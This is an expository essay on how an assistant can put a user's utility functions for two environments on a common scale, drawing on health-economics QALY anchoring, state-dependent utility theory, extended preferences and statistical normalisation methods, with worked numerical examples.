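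With many anchors A₁, …, Aₙ, the assistant can choose the λ and c that minimise the sum of the squared errors, Σ[u₁(Aᵢ) − λu₂(Aᵢ) − c]². If ū₁ and ū₂ are the average scores of the anchors in each environment, the solution is

λ = Σ[u₂(Aᵢ) − ū₂][u₁(Aᵢ) − ū₁] / Σ[u₂(Aᵢ) − ū₂]² and c = ū₁ − λū₂.

For the kettle, the lamp and the mattress, λ is 78/14, or about 5.6, and c is about 1.7. This λ is the average of the three pairwise rates, weighted by the square of each pair's distance on the country scale. The unreliable rate of 12 therefore gets a weight of 1, while the rate of 6 gets 25 and the rate of 4.5 gets 16.

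Even a perfect fit would not prove that the anchors are equally good in both places, because the test detects only anchors that shift relative to each other. Suppose the kettle, the lamp and the mattress all matter twice as much to the user in the country. The indifference probabilities would be the same as if nothing had changed, so the three anchors could line up exactly at λ = 6 when the true rate was 12.

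### Full health and death

Health economists use anchors more widely than anyone else. A health agency with a limited budget may have to compare a cancer drug that adds months of life with an asthma treatment that makes life more comfortable. It usually measures both benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Death is 0 and full health is 1 for everyone, and the agency multiplies the value of each health state by the time a person spends in it, so two years in a state valued at 0.5 count as one QALY.

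To find the values, researchers can use time trade-off, which asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. If the answer is seven, the value is 0.7. Many people find this hard. A discrete choice experiment, which asks which of two health states is better, is arguably easier, but leaves the zero and unit arbitrary. To move its values onto the QALY scale, researchers apply the two-anchor formula:

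value of h = [u(h) − u(dead)] / [u(full health) − u(dead)].

The hard part is finding u(dead). *A comparison of methods for converting DCE values* (Rowen, Brazier and Van Hout, 2014) tested several approaches on health states that combined five effects of asthma, such as breathlessness and poor sleep. The data came from 263 postal questionnaires with choice experiments and 307 interviews with time trade-offs. One approach included "immediate death" among the options in the choice experiment. Another took the worst state's value from the time trade-off interviews and rescaled the choice data to match. Adding up the published coefficients gives the worst asthma state a value of 0.15 with the first approach and 0.43 with the second, so a year's relief from it would count as 0.85 or 0.57 QALYs.

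One problem with using death as an option is that some people never choose it. Rowen and colleagues report that 15% of respondents in the UK valuation of the EQ-5D, a widely used general health questionnaire, regarded no state as worse than being dead. For another questionnaire, the SF-6D, the figure was 66%. These answers show that the respondents rank death below the worst state, but not how far below. An assistant has the same difficulty with a user who picks the bicycle over the radio 20 times out of 20. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) warned in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* that the usual statistical models make assumptions about choices between life and death that are false for some people, so the models probably put the zero in the wrong place.

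The two approaches don't always differ in the same direction, which makes the difference harder to correct for. *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, which surveyed 400 people in Barcelona, found the opposite pattern, with poor health looking worse after rescaling with a form of time trade-off than when death was included as an option.

Rowen and colleagues also tried using many anchors, fitting a straight line by least squares between the choice-experiment values and the average time trade-off values of the same states. The line predicted the time trade-off values with an average error of 0.054 with 99 states and 0.057 with only 10. The average error was 0.093 with death as an option and 0.075 with the worst state as the anchor. A hybrid model fitted to both kinds of data at once had errors between 0.052 and 0.067. This comparison gives the line and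 the hybrid model an advantage, since both were fitted to time trade-off values across the scale. Rowen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for valuing health states, so the results are relevant only if the aim is to predict time trade-off values.

Despite the similar errors, one unit on the choice scale was worth 0.142 on the QALY scale with 10 states but 0.118 with 99. The rate also depends on which set of values researchers predict from the other. With 99 states, the line explained 63% of the variation in the time trade-off values. If Rowen and colleagues had predicted the choice values from the time trade-off values and then inverted the line, the rate would have been 0.118/0.63, or about 0.19. In the purchase example, a discrepancy of this size could change an exchange rate from 6 to 9.5 and reverse the decision.

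### States worse than dead

Some states have values below 0 because people consider them worse than being dead. The two-anchor formula can still convert these values, since it also applies outside the range of the anchors. In the running example, the theatre subscription in the country is worth −2 town units, which is below the lower anchor of 10. But errors in the exchange rate have a larger effect on outcomes far outside the anchors.

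States worse than dead are harder to measure. No number of years in full health is as bad as ten years in such a state, so the traditional time trade-off uses a different question for them. The respondent compares immediate death with y years in the state followed by x years in full health, where x + y = 10. If the two are equally good, the state's value v satisfies yv + x = 0, so v = −x/y. Someone who would need nine years in full health to make up for one year in the state gives it a value of −9. Values can't exceed 1 but have no lower limit, so a few extreme answers can dominate an average.

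*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) notes that using different procedures for states better than death and states worse than death has raised concerns about whether the values are comparable. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* (Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2020) used a version with the same question for both. Respondents compare t years in full health with ten years in the state followed by ten years in full health, and the state's value is (t − 10)/10. But t can't be negative, so no state can score below −1, however bad the respondent thinks it is.

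*Drop Dead* (2020), from the Office of Health Economics, argues that neither measurement theory nor cost-effectiveness analysis requires death as an anchor. The argument is most convincing for treatments that improve health without extending life, because any two agreed states could fix the unit and the zero would cancel. But for a life-extending drug, the agency still has to decide how much an extra year in poor health is worth compared with not having that year.

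### Recent health scales

Two utility functions can share both anchors and still assign different values to the outcomes in between. Health values in the United Kingdom are an example. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) gives new values for all 3,125 states in the current version of the questionnaire, based on 1,200 time trade-off interviews. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, has used these values since 27 August 2026. The worst state has a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the 1990s value set that the new one replaced.

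*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past funding decisions and nevertheless found that the change mattered a great deal. On average, the estimated benefit of cancer drugs, which mostly extend life, rose by 12.5%. The estimated benefit of non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it fell by 37.5%, and their cost per QALY rose by 61.4%.

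For example, suppose a drug raises a patient's health from 0.4 to 0.8 on the old scale and from 0.6 to 0.85 on the new one. A year of that improvement now counts as 0.25 QALYs instead of 0.4, but an extra year of life at the lower level counts as 0.6 instead of 0.4. Biz and colleagues' results combine the new values with differences in how people answer the old and new questionnaires, so they don't isolate the effect of the values.

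Cheng and colleagues isolated the effect of the values by scoring the same 7,169 people's answers twice, once with the new values and once with a 2018 set for England, in which the worst state has a value of −0.285. The overall averages were almost identical, at 0.891 and 0.885. But for people who described their health as very bad, the averages were 0.243 with the new values and 0.313 with the 2018 ones. Two calibrations can therefore give similar values for typical outcomes but different values for the outcomes where the stakes are highest.

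*Valuing health-related quality of life*, which introduced the 2018 values, also reports far fewer states worse than dead, 5.1% compared with more than a third in the values from the 1990s. The lowest value moved from −0.594 to −0.285 and then to −0.567. The three studies used different interview methods and statistical models, which seems a more likely explanation than two changes in public opinion about severe illness.

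### Money and baskets of resources

Money may seem like a better anchor because people use it everywhere. The assistant would assume that an extra dollar is worth the same in town and in the country. This anchors a difference, so it gives λ but not c. If an extra $100 is worth 3 units on the town function and 0.5 on the country function, λ is 3/0.5 = 6.

Readers discussed this idea under Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which is about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to add up the theories' utilities. One commenter suggested giving $1 the same value in every theory. They preferred this to a method based on the best and worst results a person could bring about, because they didn't want behaviour to depend on extremely remote possibilities. Another option is to anchor on verdicts that the theories share.

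A reply pointed out that the value of one more dollar is a local property. If two functions are very similar overall but have different slopes at the person's current level of wealth, the money anchor will weight them very differently. The commenter answered that most decisions are about local changes anyway, and that diminishing returns to money connect the local slope to the rest of the function. This defence is fair for small purchases but weaker for a decision to move house.

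The money anchor works badly when money barely affects one of the functions. Suppose country life is so cheap that an extra $100 adds only 0.05 units there. Then λ is 60 and the bicycle easily wins, although the user likes it no more than before. If the extra $100 adds nothing, λ is undefined. The commenter saw this problem and suggested replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources, such as a small slice of everything the person owns. They also thought it might be harmless to give a high weight to a theory with nothing to gain from money, since it would probably not call for any. That doesn't help an assistant that will buy one of the two things anyway, because the inflated country function will determine which one.

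The commenter later realised they had wrongly assumed that a theory loses weight as it receives more money. With diminishing returns, it gains weight. An extra dollar is worth more under a theory that receives less money, so equalising the value of a dollar across theories reduces that theory's weight, and it then receives even less. The commenter still considered the proposal sensible for learning a person's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

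The same feedback affects the budget example. If utility is the logarithm of spending in both places and the assistant currently spends m₁ in town and m₂ in the country, an extra dollar is worth 1/m₁ and 1/m₂, so λ is m₂/m₁. The best town budget, M/(1 + λ), then equals m₁. With the money anchor, the calculated best split is always the one the assistant started with, so this method can never correct a bad split. The assistant could avoid this by anchoring on the same step in both places, such as an increase from $1,000 to $1,100 a month, because λ would then not depend on current spending.

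Even so, the step may not be worth the same in both places. Hammitt's *Valuing Health Risks* models a person's future utility as Q·a(w) + b(w), where w is wealth, Q is the person's expected QALYs, and b reflects the value of leaving money to others. An extra dollar adds Q·a′(w) + b′(w). On the standard assumption that money is worth more to the living than to the dead, a′ is positive, so a dollar is worth more to someone who expects a longer or healthier life. For example, if a′ is 0.1 and b′ is 1, a dollar is worth 3 units to someone who expects 20 QALYs and 2 units to someone who expects 10. If the user expects 20 QALYs in town and 10 in the country, then when a money anchor gives λ = 9, the correct value is 6, so the assistant will buy the wrong thing.

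Surveys also suggest that money and healthy years can't both be stable anchors, at least in people's stated preferences. Hammitt presents estimates of what people would pay to reduce their risk of chronic illness. The implied price of one QALY was $62.9 million for a mild illness lasting a month and $66,200 for a severe one lasting 40 years. If a dollar and a QALY each had a fixed value, these prices would be equal. Part of the gap may arise because people struggle with small probabilities, since their answers hardly changed with the length of the illness. But an assistant that relied on such answers would get very different exchange rates depending on which question it asked.

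### Anchors that change value

The main objection to anchors is that moving to a new environment may change their value too. The assistant fitted separate functions because the user wants different things in town and in the country, so it needs a reason to believe kettles and mattresses are exceptions. The error doesn't have to be large to change which purchase is better. If swapping the kettle for the mattress is worth k times as much in the country as in town, the true exchange rate is 6k, and the bicycle is the better purchase when k is above 4/3. Someone who does physical work in the country might well value a good mattress a third more.

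Health research offers some evidence of such changes. Hammitt notes that people with an impairment often report that it is less bad than others imagine. The others may be misinformed, or people with the impairment may adapt, so that their lives really do get better. They may also start to use the scale differently, so that someone who has been ill for years calls a 7 what they would once have called a 5. Researchers call this recalibration, a form of response shift. Unlike adaptation, recalibration changes the number attached to the outcome without changing the outcome's value. Which of the two has happened can't be determined from the person's ratings alone.

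Death, the zero of the health scale, may also change value. Shah and colleagues asked members of the UK public to value health states both for themselves and for a 10-year-old child. They located death in four ways, and the worst state had a higher value for the child in all four. In one model of choices between lives of different lengths, the value was −0.80 for adults and 0.06 for children. The adult and child questionnaires used different wording, which may explain part of the gap. Shah and colleagues also mention that people may be unwilling to shorten a child's life to improve its quality.

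Fixing people's own death and a child's death both at 0 has the strange effect that the worse people consider a child's death, the less curing a sick child is worth on the scale. Suppose that, before anchoring, full health is at 0 and some illness is at −8 for adults and children alike. If death is at −10 for adults, the illness has a value of 0.2, and a year's cure is worth 0.8 QALYs. If people think a child's death is worse than their own and put it at −16, the illness has a value of 0.5 for children, and a year's cure is worth 0.5 QALYs.

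Shah and colleagues observe that adult and child values need a common scale if both groups share a budget, but not if children's health care has its own budget. They add that the two are hard to separate completely, because preventing a child's death also adds years of adult life.

One response to the objection is to use a basket of anchors. If each anchored difference has an independent error of 50%, the average of 25 of them has an error of about 10%. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the anchors share, and the result depends on which anchors are in the basket. The kettle and mattress alone give a ratio of 30/5 = 6. Adding the step from a radio to the theatre subscription, worth 80 in town and nothing in the country, gives 110/5 = 22. Adding the step from a radio to the garden plot instead, worth −20 in town and 10 in the country, gives 10/15, or about 0.67. The assistant should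 therefore leave out goods that it already knows the user values differently in the two places. This is a reason not to use a slice of everything the user owns as the basket, since many possessions are useful mainly where the user lives now.

Another response is to choose anchors that are likely to be stable, such as sleep or freedom from pain. Research on health values gives this some support. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* reports that pain and discomfort remain the biggest concern in the new UK values, although anxiety, depression and problems with usual activities matter more than they did in the 1990s, and mobility and self-care matter less. NICE reports that values in other countries have also changed substantially over time.

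An anchor must also keep the same size, not just the same rank. When Cheng and colleagues compared the new UK values with the 2018 ones, people with at least one severe problem scored 0.060 lower on average with the new values, and pain accounted for 0.054 of that difference. The two studies used different methods, so people's attitudes to pain may not have changed, but even an outcome as basic as pain didn't provide the same unit in both sets of values.

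A health agency can also defend its anchors as a policy choice. Hammitt says that adding utilities across people requires a common standard, such as a healthy year or purchasing power, and that any choice of standard is arbitrary. An agency can count everyone's healthy year equally because it wants to treat people equally, without claiming that the year feels the same to each of them. This defence is less convincing for an assistant that serves one person, because the assistant aims to do what that user would want across both environments and can ask the user directly.

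## Calibrating with the person's choices between environments

The assistant can ask its user to compare life in one place with life in the other, instead of assuming that a mattress is equally good everywhere. For example, the user may be able to say whether they would rather live in the country with a bicycle or in town with a theatre subscription. If they can rank all pairs of environment and outcome, and lotteries over those pairs, a single utility function covers both places.

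### Two indifferences

Two answers are enough to link the scales. While the user lives in town, the assistant describes life in the country with the theatre subscription and asks which gamble within town would be equally good. The user settles on a 10% chance of the subscription and a 90% chance of the garden plot, which is worth 10 town units. For the country with the bicycle, they need a 70% chance of the subscription, which is worth 70. The two purchases score 0 and 10 on the country function, so

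10 = 0λ + c and 70 = 10λ + c.

This gives λ = 6 and c = 10. For the purchase made before the move, the theatre subscription scores higher, 55 to 45. The user should also live in town, where the best option is worth 100, compared with 70 in the country.

The algebra is the same as for anchors, but here the user says how good the country outcomes are. A user in a bad mood about the country might put both matches 5 units too low. That would reduce c to 5 but leave λ at 6. An error in only one match is more serious. If the bicycle had matched 90 instead of 70, λ would be 8 and the purchases would tie. The assistant can check the matches with a third question, because the garden plot in the country should also match 70.

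The user is meant to judge country life by the preferences they would have there. A town dweller who imagines keeping their town tastes might rate the country with the subscription at 60 and the country with the bicycle at 40, which gives λ = −2. No positive exchange rate fits these answers, because they reverse the country function's ranking of the two options. The user either has misunderstood the question or does not accept the preferences they would acquire.

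### When the matches run out

The user can name a match only if some town prospect is exactly as good as the country outcome. Scholz and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *Partition Dependent Expected Utility*, work out how much we can infer from a ranking when there are few matches. They divide lotteries into groups, each with its own utility function, and take as given a ranking of lotteries from all the groups. One of their axioms, Parallel Classes, makes the exchange rate between two groups constant. If lotteries p and p′ in one group are as good as q and q′, respectively, in another, then any mixture of p and p′ must be as good as the same mixture of q and q′. For the user, a coin toss in the country between the subscription and the bicycle must be as good as a town prospect worth 40, halfway between 10 and 70.

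Suppose that, in town units, the town prospects range from 0 to 100 and the country prospects from 10 to 70. Scholz and Troccoli Moretti show that when two ranges share more than one value, as these do, any change to one utility function requires the same change to the other. The ranking therefore determines both λ and c. If the worst life in the country were as good as the best life in town, the ranges would share only the value 100, which would fix c at 100 but leave λ free. If the user preferred every life in the country to every life in town, the ranges would share no values, and every positive λ would fit the ranking.

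Gambles that include both environments can still help such a user. Suppose they find the country with the subscription exactly as good as each of these two gambles:

- a 5/11 chance of the country with the bicycle, and otherwise town with the subscription;
- a 5/7 chance of the country with the bicycle, and otherwise town with the garden plot.

The answers imply c = (5/11)(c + 10λ) + (6/11)100 and c = (5/7)(c + 10λ), so c = 150 and λ = 6. Karni and Schmeidler (1980) state the general result in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. If preferences over lotteries on all the pairs satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the preferences determine one utility function for the pairs, with a single free multiplier and a single free constant.

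### Probability times scale

These gambles specify how likely each environment is, which everyday choices seldom do. Suppose the assistant only sees the user choose among things whose value depends on where the user ends up, such as season tickets and waterproof boots. Doubling λ affects these choices in the same way as doubling the odds of the country, so the assistant can infer only the ratio p₂λ/p₁ from them, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of town and country. A ratio of 6 might mean that the user thinks the two places are equally likely and λ is 6, or that the user thinks the country is three times as likely and λ is 2.

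The distinction matters when the odds change. The theatre subscription is the better purchase as long as the ratio is below 8. Suppose the user's employer announces that a posting to the country is three times as likely as one to town. If the user had thought the odds were even, the ratio rises to 18 and the assistant should buy the bicycle. If the user had already assumed the announced odds, the ratio stays at 6 and the subscription is still better.

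Decision theorists usually treat state-dependent utility as an obstacle to learning what someone believes. Leonard Savage's theory of the 1950s infers a person's probabilities from their bets. In a letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Like the wife of the man with Guillain-Barré syndrome, he may value money differently in the two outcomes. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) shows that his bets can then be misleading about his beliefs even if they satisfy all of Savage's conditions. If he would not care about money at all after her death, he bets exactly like someone certain that she will live. Similarly, a user who never spends anything on country life may think the move is impossible, or may expect not to care what they own there.

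*State-Dependent Utilities* points out that the probability an analyst infers also depends on which prize the analyst treats as having a constant value. Choosing that prize amounts to choosing an anchor, with all the same difficulties. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives an example with two currencies. Suppose a pound will be worth one dollar if some event happens and half a dollar if it doesn't, and someone is indifferent between winning a pound if it happens and winning a pound if it doesn't. If the pound is the constant prize, the event has a probability of 1/2. If the dollar is the constant prize and utility is proportional to money, the probability is 1/3, because this person values a dollar if the event happens as much as half a dollar if it doesn't.

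### Separating the odds from the stakes

The simplest remedy is to use odds that the user already accepts. If an employer assigns postings by a public draw, p₁ and p₂ are known, so λ can be calculated directly from the ratio p₂λ/p₁. Karni and Schmeidler note that Kenneth Arrow was careful to assume objective probabilities when he studied insurance for people whose preferences vary with the state of the world.

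*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) uses hypothetical odds instead. The person says what they would choose under given probabilities, and an axiom requires their actual preferences to be consistent with these hypothetical ones. If they suppose that the odds are even and their choices show a ratio of 6, then λ is 6. If their actual choices show a ratio of 18, they must think the country is three times as likely as town.

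This assumes that people can set their own beliefs aside. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) adds that the method depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability, so it may not give a unique answer. For example, the user might show a ratio of 6 when supposing even odds, but only 12 when supposing that the country is three times as likely, perhaps because they don't quite believe it. Then λ would be 6 under the first supposition and 12/3 = 4 under the second.

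Karni and Schmeidler obtain a unique answer by having the decision maker also compare lotteries that give the states different probabilities, including a certainty of one state with a certainty of another. These comparisons determine the utilities, and ordinary choices under uncertainty then reveal the beliefs. In the user's case, the comparisons show that replacing the subscription with the bicycle in the country is worth 60 town units. If the user gives that improvement as much weight as 180 units in town when making purchases, they must think the country is three times as likely as town. The method requires that the two kinds of preference agree within each environment and that the user care about something in each.

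Their example is a football fan choosing between an open stadium and the television. The fan can easily say which is better if the chance of rain is 15%. Comparing the stadium in the rain with the television on a sunny day is stranger, because the fan can't choose the weather. Baccelli calls such comparisons impossible choices and argues that any complete solution needs them, at least when the person has no influence over the state. The husband can't choose between $100 with his wife alive and nothing with his wife dead, but he may still prefer one.

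Karni and Schmeidler had already observed that people often do choose between different probabilities, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. This defence of using such choices is stronger for environments than for the weather, since many people choose where to live. If someone else chooses the user's environment, the comparison becomes hypothetical again.

Drèze uses only observable choices. His example is a sailor crossing the Atlantic who may meet a storm. Taking on a crew makes it less likely that a storm will break the mast, and tomorrow's forecast will change the odds of meeting a storm. These actions and forecasts let an observer see how the sailor's preferences between bets change with the probabilities.

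Suppose our user can apply for a job that would make the country more likely, and that a better bed would add 30 units to their utility in town and 5 in the country. Before they know where they will live, the bed is worth 30p₁ + 5λp₂. If this value is the same whether or not they apply, then 30 = 5λ and λ = 6. The assistant doesn't need to know the probabilities, only that applying changes them.

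To find out whether the two values are equal, the assistant can offer the user a choice between two coin tosses. In one, heads means applying and getting the improvement, and tails means neither. In the other, heads means applying without getting the improvement, and tails means getting the improvement without applying. If the user is indifferent between the tosses, the improvement is worth the same whether or not the user applies.

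The method also works for a user who prefers any life in the country to any life in town, because it compares only improvements. But it assumes that applying doesn't change what the user wants in either place, and a person who works in the country may want different things there from a person who retires there. It also requires as many independent sets of probabilities as there are environments. Drèze concedes that the full condition will probably fail in most situations.

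Baccelli shows that under some alternatives to expected utility theory, an observer can infer a person's beliefs from their choices even if the person can't influence events. But if the person maximises expected utility and can't influence events, their choices alone don't reveal their beliefs. An assistant has an advantage over Savage's observer because it can quote odds and ask hypothetical questions.

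All these remedies assume that the user has a common scale for the assistant to find. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that people have one. They suggest that people compare options only by values specific to the context, which may reflect their current goals or state. A university might rank two job candidates by research or by teaching, but on this view there is no further scale for deciding whether 22 extra points on a citation index outweigh 3 extra points in teaching ratings. The user's match of 70 might then depend on which concern the question brought to mind.

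Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to prove that no universal scale exists, but argue that several puzzling features of choice would be less surprising without one. They leave out choices between gambles, which the assistant asks about, but their doubt is still a good reason to ask the same questions on several occasions. If the answer is 70 one week and 95 the next, the assistant hasn't found an exchange rate.

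### Answers that differ by place

The user's answers may be stable within each environment and still differ between them. Suppose the user also spent last year in the country, and the assistant asked the same questions there. The user judged life in the country with the subscription to be as good as life in town with the garden plot, worth 0, and life in the country with the bicycle to be as good as life in town with the theatre subscription, worth 100. These answers give c = 0 and λ = 10, so the bicycle is the better purchase, by 60 to 50. They also make the best life in each place equally good, whereas the answers given in town make the best life in town 30 units better than the best life in the country.

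We can't settle the choice by averaging the rates, because the result depends on which environment's units we use. The average of 6 and 10 is 8, at which the two purchases tie. But if we express the rates as the number of country units that one town unit is worth, they become 1/6 and 1/10. Their average is 2/15, which corresponds to λ = 7.5 and favours the theatre subscription.

John Harsanyi's work on comparing people's welfare, which began in the 1950s, suggests one way to think about such conflicts, using what economists now call extended preferences. Baccelli describes the typical extended preference as a judgment, from one person's point of view, that it is better to be a second person in one situation than a third person in another. The person comparing imagines having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The assistant's question about country life with country tastes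 has the same form, but it compares the user's possible selves instead of different people.

Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. He argued that this observer would rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's utilities, as Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The purchase before the move puts the user in almost the same position, with an equal chance of becoming either of two selves. But Greaves notes that in the related theorem about combining individual rankings into an overall one, the sum is correct only if each person's utility function is chosen appropriately. The purchase also needs an appropriate λ, which has to come from the user's own extended preferences, and these differ between town and country.

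Harsanyi thought that such disagreements would disappear if everyone knew enough about what causes people's preferences. John Broome objected in 1993 that a cause of someone's preference isn't necessarily something they prefer. The user could understand how village life produces a love of gardening and still not want to become a gardener. A defender could reply that one person's selves share memories and a character, so they should agree more often than strangers do. That may be true, but in this example even the difference between 6 and 10 is enough to change the purchase.

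In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2018), Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman argue that extended preferences make more sense than critics suppose, but are not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being. They present a trilemma for anyone who holds that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Depending on its details, a theory that uses extended preferences will conflict with that view, yield too few comparisons, or take on odd commitments. The user's purchase illustrates the problem of too few comparisons. If we accept only what the town and country answers agree on, λ could be anything from 6 to 10, and the purchase remains undecided.

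A theorist could combine the conflicting extended preferences into a single ranking. In *Aggregating Extended Preferences* (2017), Greaves and Lederman show that this leads to a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. They recommend looking for rules that let the ranking of two options depend on other options. The assistant can reply that it only has to choose a purchase, not define well-being, and that it can ask the user which set of answers to follow. But the user will also be in one of the two environments when answering that question.

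The country answers may seem better because the user knew what country life was like when they gave them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people can't assess some experiences beforehand. Becoming a parent, or a vampire in her thought experiment, teaches people things they couldn't have learned any other way and can change what they care about. If country life is like this, a town dweller who has never lived in the country has no good basis for answering 10 and 70.

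Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat this as ordinary uncertainty about their own utilities. If the user thinks the country with the bicycle is equally likely to be worth 50 or 90, they can use the average, 70. People who have moved can provide evidence about these probabilities, though each reports on their own scale. Paul worries that someone who makes a major decision this way, without being able to imagine the new life from the inside, is not choosing authentically. She suggests that they ask whether they want to discover what that life is like.

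Paul's worry seems serious for a decision to become a parent, less serious for a move to the country, and barely relevant to buying a bicycle. A month's trial in the country would replace some of the user's guesses with experience. But a long enough trial might change the user's tastes, and their answers to the assistant would then reflect the tastes they had acquired in the country.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about decisions by people whose values change. Someone thinking of joining the police, for example, may expect the job to make them value conformity more. Pettigrew proposes that people evaluate their options by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. This requires a common scale, and he suggests setting it with pairs of situations whose difference matters equally to all the selves. Each pair provides an anchored difference,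 so the method fails if that difference matters more to one self than to another.

The weights also bring back the identification problem. Doubling the weight of the country self affects every choice in the same way as doubling λ, so "give both selves equal weight" isn't a definite instruction until somebody fixes the units. Another objection is that past selves have already had their chance to choose. A user who no longer enjoys the theatre gains nothing from a subscription that an earlier self wanted. One answer is that people often honour old commitments, especially if they gave up a lot for them, but this is only a weak reason to buy the subscription.

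For a purchase the user makes in town, the answers they give in town seem the natural place to start, since the user can still question and revise them. The assistant can help by showing the user last year's answers before it buys anything. The user might see that they once rated the country with a bicycle at 100 and decide to raise their present rating of 70. If the new rating is above 90 and their other answer stays at 10, the bicycle becomes the better purchase.

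## Normalising by range, mean or variance

If the assistant has no reliable anchors and can't ask the user to compare the two places, it can still use the two columns of utilities. Statistical normalisation assumes that some property of a column, such as the gap between its best and worst options, is equally large in every environment, and derives the exchange rate from that assumption.

### Six exchange rates

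All these methods use a measure of spread, S, which doubles when we double all the utilities and stays the same when we add a constant to them. They divide each function by its own spread, so

λ = S(u₁) / S(u₂).

If someone multiplies the country column by 100, S(u₂) becomes 100 times as large and λ becomes a hundredth of what it was, so the better purchase stays the same. If a function gives every option the same utility, its spread is 0 and the analyst doesn't rescale it, because it can't affect the choice.

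In the purchase example, the average utility is 32 in town and 4 in the country, and the medians are 20 and 0. Counting each of the five options once, we get these results:

| Method | Spread S | Town | Country | λ | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | best − worst | 100 | 10 | 10 | Bicycle |
| Mean-max | best − mean | 68 | 6 | 11.3 | Bicycle |
| Min-mean | mean − worst | 32 | 4 | 8 | Tie |
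| Variance | standard deviation: root of the average (u − mean)² | 34.9 | 4.9 | 7.12 | Theatre subscription |
| Mean absolute difference | average gap between two different options | 40 | 6 | 6.67 | Theatre subscription |
| Median deviation | average distance from the median | 20 | 4 | 5 | Theatre subscription |

Dividing each column by its range shows where the differences come from. Town becomes 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, and country becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Town has one option at the top and four at or near the bottom, while every country option is at one end or the other. Range normalisation uses only the highest and lowest values in each column, so λ is 10.

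The two methods based on the mean move λ in opposite directions. The mean of the rescaled options is 0.32 in town and 0.4 in the country. So in town the best option is further above the mean, which raises λ to 11.3, and the worst option is closer to the mean, which lowers λ to 8.

The last three methods measure how spread out all the options are. Three of the town options are all at 0.2, so the town column is less spread out relative to its range than the country column, and λ falls below 10. The size of the drop depends on how much weight the method gives the theatre subscription, which is far from the other options. The standard deviation gives it the most weight because it squares the distances, and the median deviation gives it the least.

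None of these numbers measures how much the user cares. If everything in the country mattered half as much to the user, the country column could stay the same, and then all six rates would too.

### Paying to take over the decision

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets four of the methods using an imagined game in which a person can give up utility to change who makes a decision. The range is the most utility the person would give up to take over the decision from a nemesis who always picks what they like least. In the example, the user would give up at most 100 town units in town and at most 10 country units in the country.

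Mean-max normalisation uses the user's gain from taking over from someone who chooses at random, which is 68 units in town and 6 in the country. Min-mean normalisation uses the gain from replacing the nemesis with the random chooser. The mean absolute difference is the average gain from getting the better of two randomly drawn options instead of the worse. Each method treats its gain as equal in the two environments. Variance normalisation doesn't fit this framework because it depends on squared utilities.

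One reader asked what it could mean to pay utility. Another answered that the user accepts something bad outside the game to get a better result inside it. This makes sense within one environment, but it doesn't put different environments on a common scale, since the user pays in town units in town and in country units in the country. If the user paid in dollars and we treated a dollar as equally valuable in both places, we would be using money as the anchor again.

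The framework does help to show which comparison each method relies on. Armstrong wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that mean-max appealed to him most, because moving the result from random to best is in a sense an agent's whole job. He saw no particular meaning in min-mean. He also doubted that the worst possible result should matter, as it does for the range, and suspected that counting it could leave the system open to extortion. For an assistant buying a bicycle, a nemesis and a shopper who picks at random both seem strange standards of comparison.

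### Giving each function an equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a principled way to choose between these methods. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and picks the option with the highest expected value across the theories. They propose a "principle of equal say", under which theories the person has equal confidence in should, in some sense, have equal influence on the person's decisions. For the assistant, this would mean giving equal influence to equally likely environments, though equal influence may not be the right aim there.

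Economists were discussing range normalisation by 1970 as a way to compare people's utilities, and the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the analogous rule for moral theories in 2000. The two methods based on the mean come from critics who wanted to show that the range was an arbitrary choice. Amartya Sen pointed out that one could just as well set the worst option to 0 and make the utilities add up to 1, which amounts to min-mean normalisation when every function covers the same number of options. Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't instead give every function the same mean and the same maximum.

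Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both mean-max and min-mean normalisation by comparing mirror-image functions. A top-heavy function puts most options near the top and a few far below, such as 100, 100, 100, 100, 0. A bottom-heavy function does the reverse, such as 0, 0, 0, 0, 100. It seems the gap of 100 should count equally in both. But the best option is 20 above the mean in the first and 80 above it in the second, so mean-max normalisation gives each unit of the top-heavy function four times as much weight. Min-mean normalisation has the opposite bias.

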